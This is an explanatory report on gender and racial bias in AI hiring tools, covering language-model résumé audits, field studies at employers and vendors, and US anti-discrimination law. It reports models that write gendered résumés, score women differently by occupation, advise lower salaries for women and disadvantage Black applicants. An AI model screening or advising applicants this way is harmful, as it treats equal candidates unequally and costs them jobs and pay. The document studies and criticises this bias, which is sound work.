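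When the models wrote résumés, they more often described women than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program still correctly identified in 81 percent of cases whether the model had written the résumé for a man or a woman.

For comparison, the best classifier in *Bias in Bios* predicted gender correctly for 68.2 percent of real people's biographies with names and pronouns removed. The two figures come from different kinds of text and different tests, so they don't prove that language models write in a more gendered way than people do. But they show a new way for proxies to enter a résumé, since an employer can delete the applicant's name and still receive wording that the applicant's own software generated because of her gender.

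Stanford University (2025) reports that ChatGPT, given the same initial information about hypothetical men and women, wrote work histories that made the women look younger and less experienced. When researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, it gave the highest ratings to older men.

In the Bocconi experiment, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold 10 percent or less of the jobs. Women had an advantage of about the same size in occupations where they hold more than 80 percent. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

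The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stated gender. For example, a résumé written for a man might score 80, and the same text might score 79 when relabeled as a woman's. That one-point drop would be due to the stated gender. If a résumé written for a woman scored 78 under the same label, the further one-point drop would be due to the wording. Antipov reports that both effects occurred, so a woman could lose points when the model wrote her résumé and again when a model scored it.

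An ordinary paired audit uses the same text for both candidates, so it would miss the loss caused by wording. Gao and colleagues' results therefore show how models treat a finished profile, but not how a language model may have changed it beforehand.

The researchers then simulated a first round of screening. In occupations with fewer than 10 percent women, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. This gap is more serious when fewer people pass. If 50 percent of men passed, 45.2 percent of women would, an impact ratio of 0.90. If only 10 percent of men passed, 5.2 percent of women would, and the ratio would be 0.52.

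When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries that were on average 1.6 percent lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large gender pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, that the models' gap is far smaller than the real pay gap. But an applicant may treat the suggestion as an objective valuation and ask for less than a man with the same record would.

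*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) also found higher salary recommendations for men. Stating that the person was a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408, and the recommendation was higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. Across 80,000 queries, four models also recommended higher salaries when only a name indicated that the person was a man. A model could therefore favor a woman for an interview and still advise her to ask for less money.

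A model's gender gaps in hiring and pay recommendations can differ without being inconsistent. When asked for a salary figure, the model may predict what such a person earns, and men do earn more on average. A question about a candidate's suitability refers less directly to the existing market. Researchers therefore can't infer a model's pay gap from its hiring gap, or the reverse.

### Asking the model to be fair

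The Bocconi team also tested whether instructions could reduce the bias. According to Antipov, simply asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favor women raised women's scores far too much, regardless of occupation. Carrasco Farré puts this overcorrection at more than 20 percent, over seven times the original disadvantage in the most male-dominated jobs.

An instruction to favor women doesn't fit the problem well because it applies in every occupation. It would boost women in nursing, where they already had an advantage, as well as women in construction. An effective correction would have to raise women's scores in some occupations and men's in others, by a few percent at most, and a sentence in a prompt offers no obvious way to control the amount.

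More detail about the candidate's education and experience reduced the differences in what the models wrote, presumably because they had fewer gaps to fill with stereotypes, but the bias in scoring persisted. The scoring model may react partly to the gender label itself, which the added detail doesn't remove.

Prompt wording can change an audit's results, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about a company to a simple prompt. Gao and colleagues used a prompt closer to the simple kind. It included the company, job title, location and date of the advert, but none of the duties or requirements, and it required a one-word answer. The researchers also turned off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. The same models might behave differently with a full job description or if they could reason before answering.

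### Does averaging over occupations explain the conflict?

Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi results explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. Gaps that favor men in some occupations and women in others cancel out in an average, so a model can look fair overall without being fair in any occupation.

The mix of jobs can even determine which gender an audit finds to be at a disadvantage. Suppose a model scores women 2.7 percent lower in male-dominated jobs, 2.7 percent higher in female-dominated jobs and the same as men in the rest. If half of an audit's jobs are male-dominated and a fifth are female-dominated, the average gap is

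$$0.5 \times (-2.7) + 0.2 \times 2.7 = -0.81 \text{ percent},$$

and the auditor concludes that the model favors men. With the proportions reversed, the gap is +0.81 percent, and a different auditor concludes that the same model favors women.

This could explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues selected entry-level jobs by searching for titles containing words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". That search would probably miss most jobs for truck drivers and electricians, so the audit may have included few of the jobs in which women do worst.

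But averaging can't explain why models in the same audit differ. Gao and colleagues used the same adverts for every model, yet women's advantage ranged from −1.92 to 5.80 points. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-turbo must have responded differently to the same names and jobs.

A more plausible account is that each model has a general lean toward one gender as well as stereotypes about occupations. For example, a model might add 2 points for women in every job and 3 points for whichever gender is more common in the job. Women would then lead by 5 points in nursing and trail by 1 point in truck driving. Without the general lean, they would lead by 3 in nursing and trail by 3 in truck driving. The Bocconi average near zero suggests that the average lean across those six models was small, though some could still favor women and others men.

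### Forced choices and the order of candidates

The way researchers ask for a decision also affects the size of the gap they measure. Suppose a model internally rates a woman at 80.2 and an equally qualified man at 80.0. If it has to give each a whole-number score, both get 80 and the audit finds no gap. If it has to choose between them, it picks the woman every time, so the same 0.2-point preference produces the largest possible gap.

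Rozado found that the models favored women when comparing two résumés but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one résumé at a time. His results are therefore good evidence of a preference for women but poor evidence that it is large. In real hiring, the preference would matter most when an employer compares finalists with very similar qualifications.

Forcing a model to choose can make a preference for either men or women look bigger, but it doesn't explain the direction of the gap. The models in the experiment with 332,044 adverts also had to choose between a man and a woman, and most of them favored men.

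Rozado also found that models tended to choose the candidate listed first. If an audit always listed the man first, a model that picked the first candidate 60 percent of the time regardless of gender would appear to favor men by 20 percentage points. Rozado guarded against this by swapping the names. The audits by Gao and colleagues and by An and colleagues had the models judge one candidate at a time, so order can't explain why those two audits disagree.

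The order in which two résumés are presented to a model may affect an applicant more than gender does. An employer that asks a model to compare two similar people could reject one mainly because her résumé came second. Balancing the order across thousands of tests removes this effect from the average gender gap, but the order can still affect an individual applicant.

### Post-training as a cause

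Many language models favor women on average, which is harder to explain than stereotyping would be, because the models learn from text that links men with engineering and women with nursing. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training between 2023 and 2024 pushed the models toward women and minority candidates, and that later methods brought some of them back toward neutrality.

Their own evidence for this is indirect. They compared finished models that also differed in size, training text and developer, and they had no version of any model from before its post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, so its results don't show what an unadjusted model would do. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored white candidates and the only one that significantly favored men, as one would expect if a single adjustment affected both biases.

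In an experiment with 29 models and 177 occupations, researchers compared the same models before and after post-training. They found only small demographic effects beforehand, but post-training made the advantage for women about five times as large and had a similar effect on the advantage for Black candidates. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates, so it didn't favor every group that faces discrimination. These results are much better evidence for Gao and colleagues' explanation than their own comparison of model generations.

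Post-training seems to be less effective at removing stereotypes about occupations. *How far can bias go?* (2024) studied OLMo, a language model whose training text is public. It compared how often that text linked each occupation with men or women and how strongly the model did so. The model exaggerated the links in the text. Training it to follow instructions weakened the bias somewhat but left the overall stereotypes in place. All six models in the Bocconi experiment had also been through post-training and still favored men in male-dominated jobs.

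These results are consistent with a model having both an overall bias toward one gender and stereotypes about particular jobs. Post-training can change how the model treats women on average without removing the stereotypes. A developer that checks only the average could therefore close the average gap and still leave women at a disadvantage in engineering and men at a disadvantage in nursing.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers warn against treating the newer pattern as a fix for unfairness, because it may be an overcorrection with its own undesirable effects. Gao and colleagues also object to a preference in either direction. A rejected candidate has the same complaint whether Claude 3 Haiku chose a woman over an otherwise identical man or GPT-3.5-turbo did the reverse.

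### Names, labels and other cues

An audit must tell the model the applicant's gender, and the choice of cue can change the result. The Bocconi team mainly stated the gender directly, then repeated part of the experiment with male and female names. With names, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for them.

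Such a difference could have at least two causes. A name is weaker evidence of gender than a statement, and it also has other associations. An explicit label may lead a model to treat the prompt as a test of discrimination, or to treat gender as relevant to the task. Most résumés contain a name and no statement of gender, so audits with names are closer to ordinary screening. Direct statements are more realistic for testing a chatbot's salary advice, where a user may mention that she is a woman.

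Neither method covers the proxies for gender that remain after an employer removes the name. A paired audit could test them by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" on a résumé, or a women's college to a similar mixed one. Such a change can alter more than the implied gender, since no two colleges have exactly the same reputation.

### From audits to real hiring

How much a percentage-point gap hurts candidates depends on how many of them advance. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of 2.12 points with the 1.6 points they cite for human employers, and conclude that the model's gap is larger. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, a gap of 3.2 points meant that Black applicants received a third fewer callbacks than white applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points meant that Black candidates advanced about 2.3 percent less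 often than white candidates.

The audits also use the researchers' own prompts and cut-offs. An employer might combine the model's score with a skills test, rank only the top 20 applicants, or buy a product whose vendor keeps the prompt secret. The same language model could therefore produce a large gender gap at one company and none at another. Antipov stresses that the Bocconi experiment does not show that real employers reject women at the simulated rates, and that it covered only English and the US labor market.

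A recruiter may also overrule the model or follow it without much thought. None of these audits tracked whether real applicants got an interview or a job, which would require employers' records.

Because the résumés are identical, the audits also can't test whether a model chooses good employees. They can show that a model treats two equal candidates differently, but not whether it recognizes the better candidate when two people differ, or whether it does so less reliably for women. A model that picked people at random would have no gender gap in a large enough audit.

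Audit results go out of date quickly. The six models in the Bocconi experiment all had newer competitors by the time PNAS published the results. Results also differ among models from the same company: the three OpenAI models in the table above have gaps of −1.92, +1.85 and −0.11 points. An employer that relies on a published audit may therefore be using an untested model and an untested prompt. Carrasco Farré argues for auditing each occupation separately, since a system could pass on its average while being unfair in most of the jobs it screens for. Even the Bocconi experiment, with 60 résumés per model and occupation, would give only a rough estimate for any one model in any one job.

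## Hiring algorithms in real recruitment

A few employers and vendors have let researchers study how hiring tools treat real applicants. Three of the main studies compared a screening tool with human recruiters, and women did better with the tool in all three. The largest study, which had no human comparison, found only a small gender gap but clear disadvantages for Black and Asian applicants.

### A randomized test at a software employer

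The closest thing to a fair test of Amazon's idea took place at another large company, which was hiring software engineers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes how the company trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The model used more than a million features, including schools, past employers, skills and the words on the résumé. The label was whether the applicant had received a job offer, so applicants rejected without an interview counted as failures. Cowgill notes that models of this kind generally leave out names and demographic data, but the rest of the text stayed in, including any clues to gender.

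The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 who, by its estimate, had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half in the usual way, along with everyone the model had not flagged. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

On their own, recruiters interviewed about 50 of every 100 flagged applicants. The automatic interviews raised this to 80, and the remaining 20 had withdrawn. The 30 extra interviewees are the informative ones, because the model approved them and recruiters would have rejected them. Their success rate follows from the difference between the two randomly chosen halves:

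$$\frac{\text{extra offers per 100 flagged applicants}}{\text{extra interviews per 100 flagged applicants}} \approx \frac{11}{30} \approx 37\%$$

These candidates were 14 percent more likely to get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters approved. They also accepted about 87 percent of their offers, an unusually high rate. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by how much code they added and deleted. The productivity result depends on few people, since the experiment had about 400 applicants in the automatic group and produced about 120 extra interviews and perhaps 40 extra hires.

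Cowgill lists women among the groups whose hiring rose, along with racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. He gives no figures for women, and in the 2020 draft the section on differences between groups has a heading but no text. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not include the study among his selected publications. His claim about women therefore deserves less confidence than the overall result. The model also could not reject anyone in this experiment, so the results don't show how women would have fared if it had replaced the recruiters.

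### How a model can improve on the people who trained it

The result was better than expected, because training on the company's label should have made the model copy past bias. In the earlier example of a manager who held women to a higher bar, a model that counted every rejected applicant as a failure learned to favor men. Cowgill's explanation is that real recruiters are inconsistent. Decisions vary with a recruiter's mood, or with which recruiter opens the file. Some applicants from a disfavored group therefore get an interview by luck, and the record shows how well they did.

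Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between one woman and one man, and can interview only one of them. The women in this pool are better, passing 60 percent of their interviews, while the men pass 30 percent. The recruiter prefers men but sometimes picks the woman anyway. If $q$ is how often that happens, the share of each group with a recorded success is

$$\text{women: } q \times 0.6 \qquad \text{men: } (1 - q) \times 0.3$$

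A model trained on this record always picks the group with the higher share:

| Recruiter picks the woman | Women's recorded success | Men's recorded success | Model picks | Interviews passed, recruiter's picks | Interviews passed, model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | The man | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | The man | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | The woman | 42% | 60% |

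The model exactly copies the bias of a perfectly consistent recruiter. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model makes the bias worse, because it removes the occasional lucky choice of a woman without having learned from it. Once the recruiter picks the woman more than a third of the time, the model overturns the bias.

This argument holds only if the disfavored group is better than the favored one. If the women and men in the example passed equally often, the model would pick the man whenever the recruiter picked women less than half the time, so the recruiter's inconsistency would not help the women. Cowgill's theory therefore fits a company that has been overlooking unusually strong candidates better than one that treats equal candidates unequally. Biased interviews also weaken the argument. If the interviewers failed half of the women who deserved to pass, women's recorded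 pass rate would drop to 30 percent, the same as men's, and the model would again favor men.

Even when the model picks the right group, it underrates that group. At 40 percent, women appear in the record to be a third more successful than men, but they are twice as successful. Cowgill proves that this kind of training removes the bias completely only if the recruiters chose at random.

Developers often test hiring models by how closely they match past hiring decisions. A model that corrects a bias in those decisions matches them poorly, so a developer could easily reject the best model.

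### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

*Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tests a model that seeks out overlooked applicants, which is a more efficient way to learn about them than waiting for recruiters to make lucky exceptions. The economists used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 percent of applicants on their résumés, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire.

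The researchers built two models. The standard one ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploration model also gives applicants a bonus when that estimate is uncertain.

1. Estimate each kind of applicant's chance from past interviews. Say the company has interviewed 1,000 people with a common background and hired 100, or 10 percent. It has interviewed 25 people with a rare background and hired 2, or 8 percent.
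2. Calculate the margin of error of each estimate. For a share $p$ based on $n$ interviews, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That gives 0.9 percentage points for the common background and 5.4 for the rare one.
3. Add the margin to the estimate. The common background scores 10.9 and the rare one 13.4, so the exploration model interviews people with the rare background. The standard model would interview the others.
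4. Record what happens and recalculate. If the company interviews 75 more people with the rare background and hires 4, their estimate falls to 6 percent and their score to 8.4, and the model goes back to the common background. If it hires 10, the estimate rises to 12 percent, and the rare background now wins even without a bonus.

The standard model would have stayed at step 1, and the company would never have found out. The bonus goes to any applicant the company knows little about, whether because of an unusual degree, career or demographic group, so it requires no quota.

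| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did. HR Dive reported that in an earlier version of the study, the exploration model selected fewer women than the standard models, probably because women were a third of the applicants, so the company already knew a good deal about them and the bonus did little for them. The standard model helped women but cut the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, which an employer checking only for gender bias would have missed.

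Li and her colleagues also tested the exploration model without data on applicants' gender, race and ethnicity. Removing that data mainly led the model to choose more Asian applicants and fewer white ones. It still chose more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did.

All of these results come from running the models on old records, not from a live trial. The records lack outcomes for people the company never interviewed (the selective labels problem), so the researchers used the outcomes of similar applicants who did get an interview. This would mislead if recruiters had noticed something about the rejected applicants that isn't in the data. But the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same information as the models. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and people chosen by strict recruiters did no better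 than people chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters were good at spotting strong candidates in ways the data don't capture, the strict ones should have chosen a better group.

The larger weakness is that the researchers defined quality as whether the company hired the person. If its interviewers were biased, the models learned from their bias. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small subset of hires, and both models' scores tracked these better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. Women made up 33 percent of applicants and 34 percent of hires, so this company's record had no obvious skew against women for the models to learn. Bias may have been harder to avoid for Amazon's technical jobs.

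### When applicants and evaluators know about the AI

A hiring tool can also change who applies and how people judge the applications. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) ran a field experiment on each effect in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*. In the experiment on who applies, they advertised a real web developer job and invited job seekers to complete an application. They told a randomly chosen group that AI software would assess their applications and told the others that a hiring team would.

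Women were more likely to finish the application when they expected AI to assess it, and men were less likely to. This closed 36 percent of the gap between men's and women's completion rates, and the applications were no worse. In the researchers' surveys, a partial explanation was that applicants expected different amounts of bias from software and from people. (Avery and colleagues put women's gain relative to men at about 30 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the 36 percent, because the original gap would have to have been over 80 points. A gain of 30 percent seems more likely.)

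For the other experiment, they recruited people who hire in the technology sector to score the applications, and varied what these evaluators could see:

| What the evaluators saw | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Application with the name | Substantially lower |
| Application without the name | Equal |
| Application with the name and the AI's score | Equal |

Removing the name closed the gap here, which supports the idea that hiding gender works better on people than on trained models. An AI score also closed the gap, even when the name was visible. Across both experiments, Avery and colleagues found that AI increased women's share of the top tenth of applicants by 160 percent. For example, a 10 percent share would become 26 percent.

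The evaluators may have closed the gap by moving toward the AI's score, in which case the effect depends on the score being fair. Avery and colleagues calculate that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women for fewer of them to reach the top than without AI. Recruiters in Cowgill's study also deferred to the model. They agreed with its choices 60 percent of the time when they judged independently and 85 percent when they knew what it had chosen. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of one race, and concluded that biased recommendations limit people's agency. Having a recruiter review the output is therefore a weak safeguard against a biased tool.

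The effect on applications may not hold everywhere. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people wrote an application and then decided whether to submit it. Women were 4.6 percentage points less likely to apply when ChatGPT alone would evaluate the application than when a human would, and men were 3.2 points less likely. Women who disliked competition were the most easily deterred, although the AI rated their applications highest. Telling participants whether evaluators would know their gender made no difference.

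Both results could be right. Avery and colleagues studied a field in which women have good reason to expect bias from people, while the online participants competed for prize money in an invented hiring process. The field experiment is the better guide to technology jobs, but employers in other fields shouldn't assume that announcing an AI screener will attract women.

### Four million applications at pymetrics

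Each of these studies followed one employer or one vacancy. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that screened applicants with pymetrics' online games between 2018 and 2022.

The vendor trained its models on current staff, which can penalize women even when a company hires fairly, but the gender gap was small. The models recommended 55.1 percent of women and 55.7 percent of men. Position by position, 17 showed adverse impact on women and one on men, out of roughly 970 with enough data. The results by race were much worse:

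| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Men | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| White women | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Black women | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 9.7% | 35.4% |

These percentages are adjusted for testing hundreds of positions at once, since some would appear to show adverse impact by chance. Without the adjustment, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 percent. If Black applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

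Almost 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. A check on gender alone would miss this, because white women did well and Black men did about as badly as Black women.

The small gender gap has at least two possible explanations. Playing a game may reveal less about gender than writing a résumé does. The vendor also aimed to correct every model for bias before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the uncorrected models, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Racial gaps remained despite the correction, possibly because the people on whom the vendor tested a model differed from those who later applied for the job.

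Gender was also missing for about half of applicants, and gaps are rarely statistically significant for positions with few applicants. The count of seventeen positions is therefore probably too low, although the nearly equal overall rates suggest that there is no large gap in the rest.

### Pooled rates and single jobs

The vendor's researchers had earlier pooled all its applications and found no group with a ratio below four-fifths. But for Black applicants, the ratio was below four-fifths in 82 positions. In audits of language models, averages also hid gender gaps within individual occupations.

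Pooling can also create a gap that no job has. Suppose one job accepts 80 percent of its applicants and another accepts 20 percent, with no difference between men and women in either. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the easier job, and 20 men and 80 women for the harder one, the pooled figures are

$$\text{men: } \frac{64 + 4}{100} = 68\% \qquad \text{women: } \frac{16 + 16}{100} = 32\%$$

The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, even though men and women are treated identically for both jobs. Pooling can therefore make a biased vendor look fair, or a fair one look biased. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, which is also how US guidelines define adverse impact. But many positions have too few applicants for a clear result.

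Pooling results hid most of the adverse impact even when the jobs were similar. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but one in six positions showed adverse impact.

When employers use the same vendor, an applicant's chances at those employers also become linked. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3 percent if each application had independently carried a 42 percent risk of rejection, the average for pymetrics. In the large résumé audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, where employers made their own choices, rejections at different companies were close to independent. A biased model can therefore disadvantage the same applicant at several employers, while a biased recruiter affects only applicants to one company.

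### Better than whom?

In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI summary of their study, Bommasani and colleagues write that the pymetrics tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase because it compared the models' recommendation rates with equal rates across racial groups, not with the choices of recruiters at the same employers. The nearest human benchmark is the audit by Kline, Rose and Walters. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 7 percent of positions in that audit discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names, somewhat below the 10.6 percent in the pymetrics study. But the audit used equally qualified invented applicants, while pymetrics' real applicants may have differed in relevant ways. Some employers in the audit probably used software as well.

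Human recruiters, the benchmark for hiring algorithms, treat women differently from study to study. In Avery and colleagues' study, evaluators gave women lower ratings when they could see names. In NBER's *Gender Discrimination in Hiring for STEM*, more than 200 recruiters passed résumés with male and female names at the same average rate. But they expected the women to earn about $1,000 a year less and were less likely to see them as software developers. The same tool could therefore help women at one company and harm them at another.

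*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper on another field experiment, compared an AI tool with recruiters who assessed the same applicants. The tool scored women higher relative to men than the recruiters did. It was also substantially better at predicting who later found employment, so the higher scores for women don't seem to have reduced its accuracy. However, later employment depends partly on other employers' biases.

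The Amazon case doesn't show whether the tool treated women worse than recruiters did. Dastin's sources said the tool penalized the word "women's", which no fair tool should do, but they didn't describe how Amazon's recruiters treated the same résumés. If recruiters had marked such résumés down by the equivalent of two stars and the tool by one, women would have gained from switching to the tool. Cowgill found this kind of reversal in the company model he studied, whose weights often had the opposite sign from its actual effect. The model could penalize a characteristic and still help the people who had it, because recruiters penalized it more.

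Amazon's tool, by contrast, reportedly made almost random recommendations. Cowgill's company may have got more useful predictions because it trained its model for a single kind of job on several hundred thousand applications, instead of splitting its records as Amazon did.

An employer choosing between a tool and its current recruiters needs to know which treats women better. But that comparison can't justify marking a woman down for her gender, even if a recruiter would have marked her down further. Li and her colleagues' results also show why beating the recruiters is a low standard. Their standard model found far more people worth hiring than the recruiters did, but their exploration model did nearly as well while selecting almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews that the standard model did.

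### Which companies let researchers in

Companies that open their records to researchers are unlikely to be typical. The employer that Li and her colleagues studied was struggling to recruit from underrepresented groups, so it had a reason to want answers. The vendor pymetrics marketed its models as corrected for bias and had already published research on them. In *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, the vendor Sapia.ai presents Avery and colleagues' experiments as a test of its own product. A vendor that suspects its tool is biased has little to gain from such a study, so the published results probably make hiring software as a whole look less biased than it is. Leaks are skewed the other way, toward failures, because people have little reason to leak news that a tool works well.

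This favorable selection doesn't mean that the companies controlled the findings. pymetrics could review Bommasani and colleagues' paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it could not veto the results, which were not good publicity. The researchers worry that their paper will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access. Their agreement ran until the end of 2025 and required them to delete the data afterward, so other researchers can't use their copy to check, for example, whether the 17 positions with adverse impact on women were in mostly male occupations.

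## What the law lets employers do with applicants' gender

Employers delete gender from hiring models largely for legal reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of sex. A list of inputs without gender is the simplest evidence that a model didn't reject applicants for that reason. But applicants can also use Title VII to challenge a practice that doesn't use gender but still produces unequal results, and leaving gender out of the inputs is no defense against that kind of claim.

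### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It can be unlawful even when the statistics behind it are accurate. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a pension plan that charged women about 15 percent more than men because women live longer on average. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, an employer probably could not use the gender-aware model from the career-break example, even though it was more accurate than the gender-blind one.

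Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between, say, men and women. The impact ratio is one way to measure this.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
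3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

The 1991 law also limits how an employer can fix a disparity. It forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of sex or race. Congress was reacting to a practice in which government employment offices ranked each applicant's aptitude score only against the scores of others of the same race. The ban seems to rule out the separate cut-offs for men and women that Lipton and colleagues defend, at least if a résumé score counts as an employment-related test, a term the statute does not define.

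### Gender in training but not in scoring

It is less clear whether a developer may use gender to train a model but not to score applicants, as Pope and Sydnor propose.

The argument that developers may lawfully consider gender when choosing a model's weights relies on the wording of the ban, which prohibits changing scores on the basis of sex. Two applicants with identical résumés get identical scores, so nobody's score has been changed on that basis. The argument against it is that the developer considered gender when choosing the weights, and this changed who got interviews.

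Both sides cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also wrote that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that *Ricci* therefore leaves room to audit an algorithm and revise it for future use. On that view, retraining a model between hiring rounds is much safer than rescoring people who already have their results.

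The purpose of the correction probably matters too. A method designed to equalize selection rates, as in the example of rewarding long hair, looks more like a preference for women than Pope and Sydnor's method does. The Supreme Court has not decided whether either method is lawful, so a cautious employer has a reason to delete gender at both stages, even where that leaves more bias in the model.

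### How the two doctrines would apply to Amazon's tool

Amazon denies that it used its abandoned tool to reject applicants. If it had, a claim of disparate treatment would have been harder to prove because nobody is known to have told the models to penalize women. But the word "women's" is so close to an explicit reference to gender that a court might treat the penalty on it as a rule about sex. The claim would have been stronger if Amazon had kept using the tool after learning of the problem in 2015. A court could then infer that Amazon wanted the result, though knowledge alone is not usually enough to prove intent.

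Disparate impact fits the case better. The applicants would have needed selection rates for men and women, which Amazon never published, and would have had to connect any gap between those rates to the tool. Amazon would then have had to defend the tool as job-related, which would have been difficult if its recommendations were almost random, as Dastin's sources said.

Making a hiring model treat the word "women's" as neutral on every résumé, as Amazon's engineers did, carries little legal risk because the same rule applies to all applicants. Adding points to every woman's score to cancel the remaining penalty would probably have violated the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans adjusting employment test scores based on sex.

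### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, as President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed in April 2025. The order makes it hard for the EEOC to act on hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally, although the agency's strategic plan lists such technology as a priority, according to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to its chair. The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

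In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. Under the department's reading of Title VII, an employer only needs to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" would create liability. Almost any model trained on data about successful employees would meet that standard.

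Former federal equal-employment officials dispute the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two doctrines as compatible and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost an investigator with the power to demand records. That loss matters more for software than for older practices such as minimum height rules, because applicants can see a height rule but usually can't see their score.

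The EEOC has also withdrawn support for deliberate efforts to hire more women. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The underlying Supreme Court decisions still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). In one, from 1987, the Court upheld a county agency's promotion of a woman to road dispatcher under a plan that counted sex as one factor. An employer that relied on that decision today to tune a hiring model would be taking a considerable risk.

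### States moving the other way

California's rules on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring software and cover proxies, which they define as characteristics closely correlated with a protected one. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested the software for bias.

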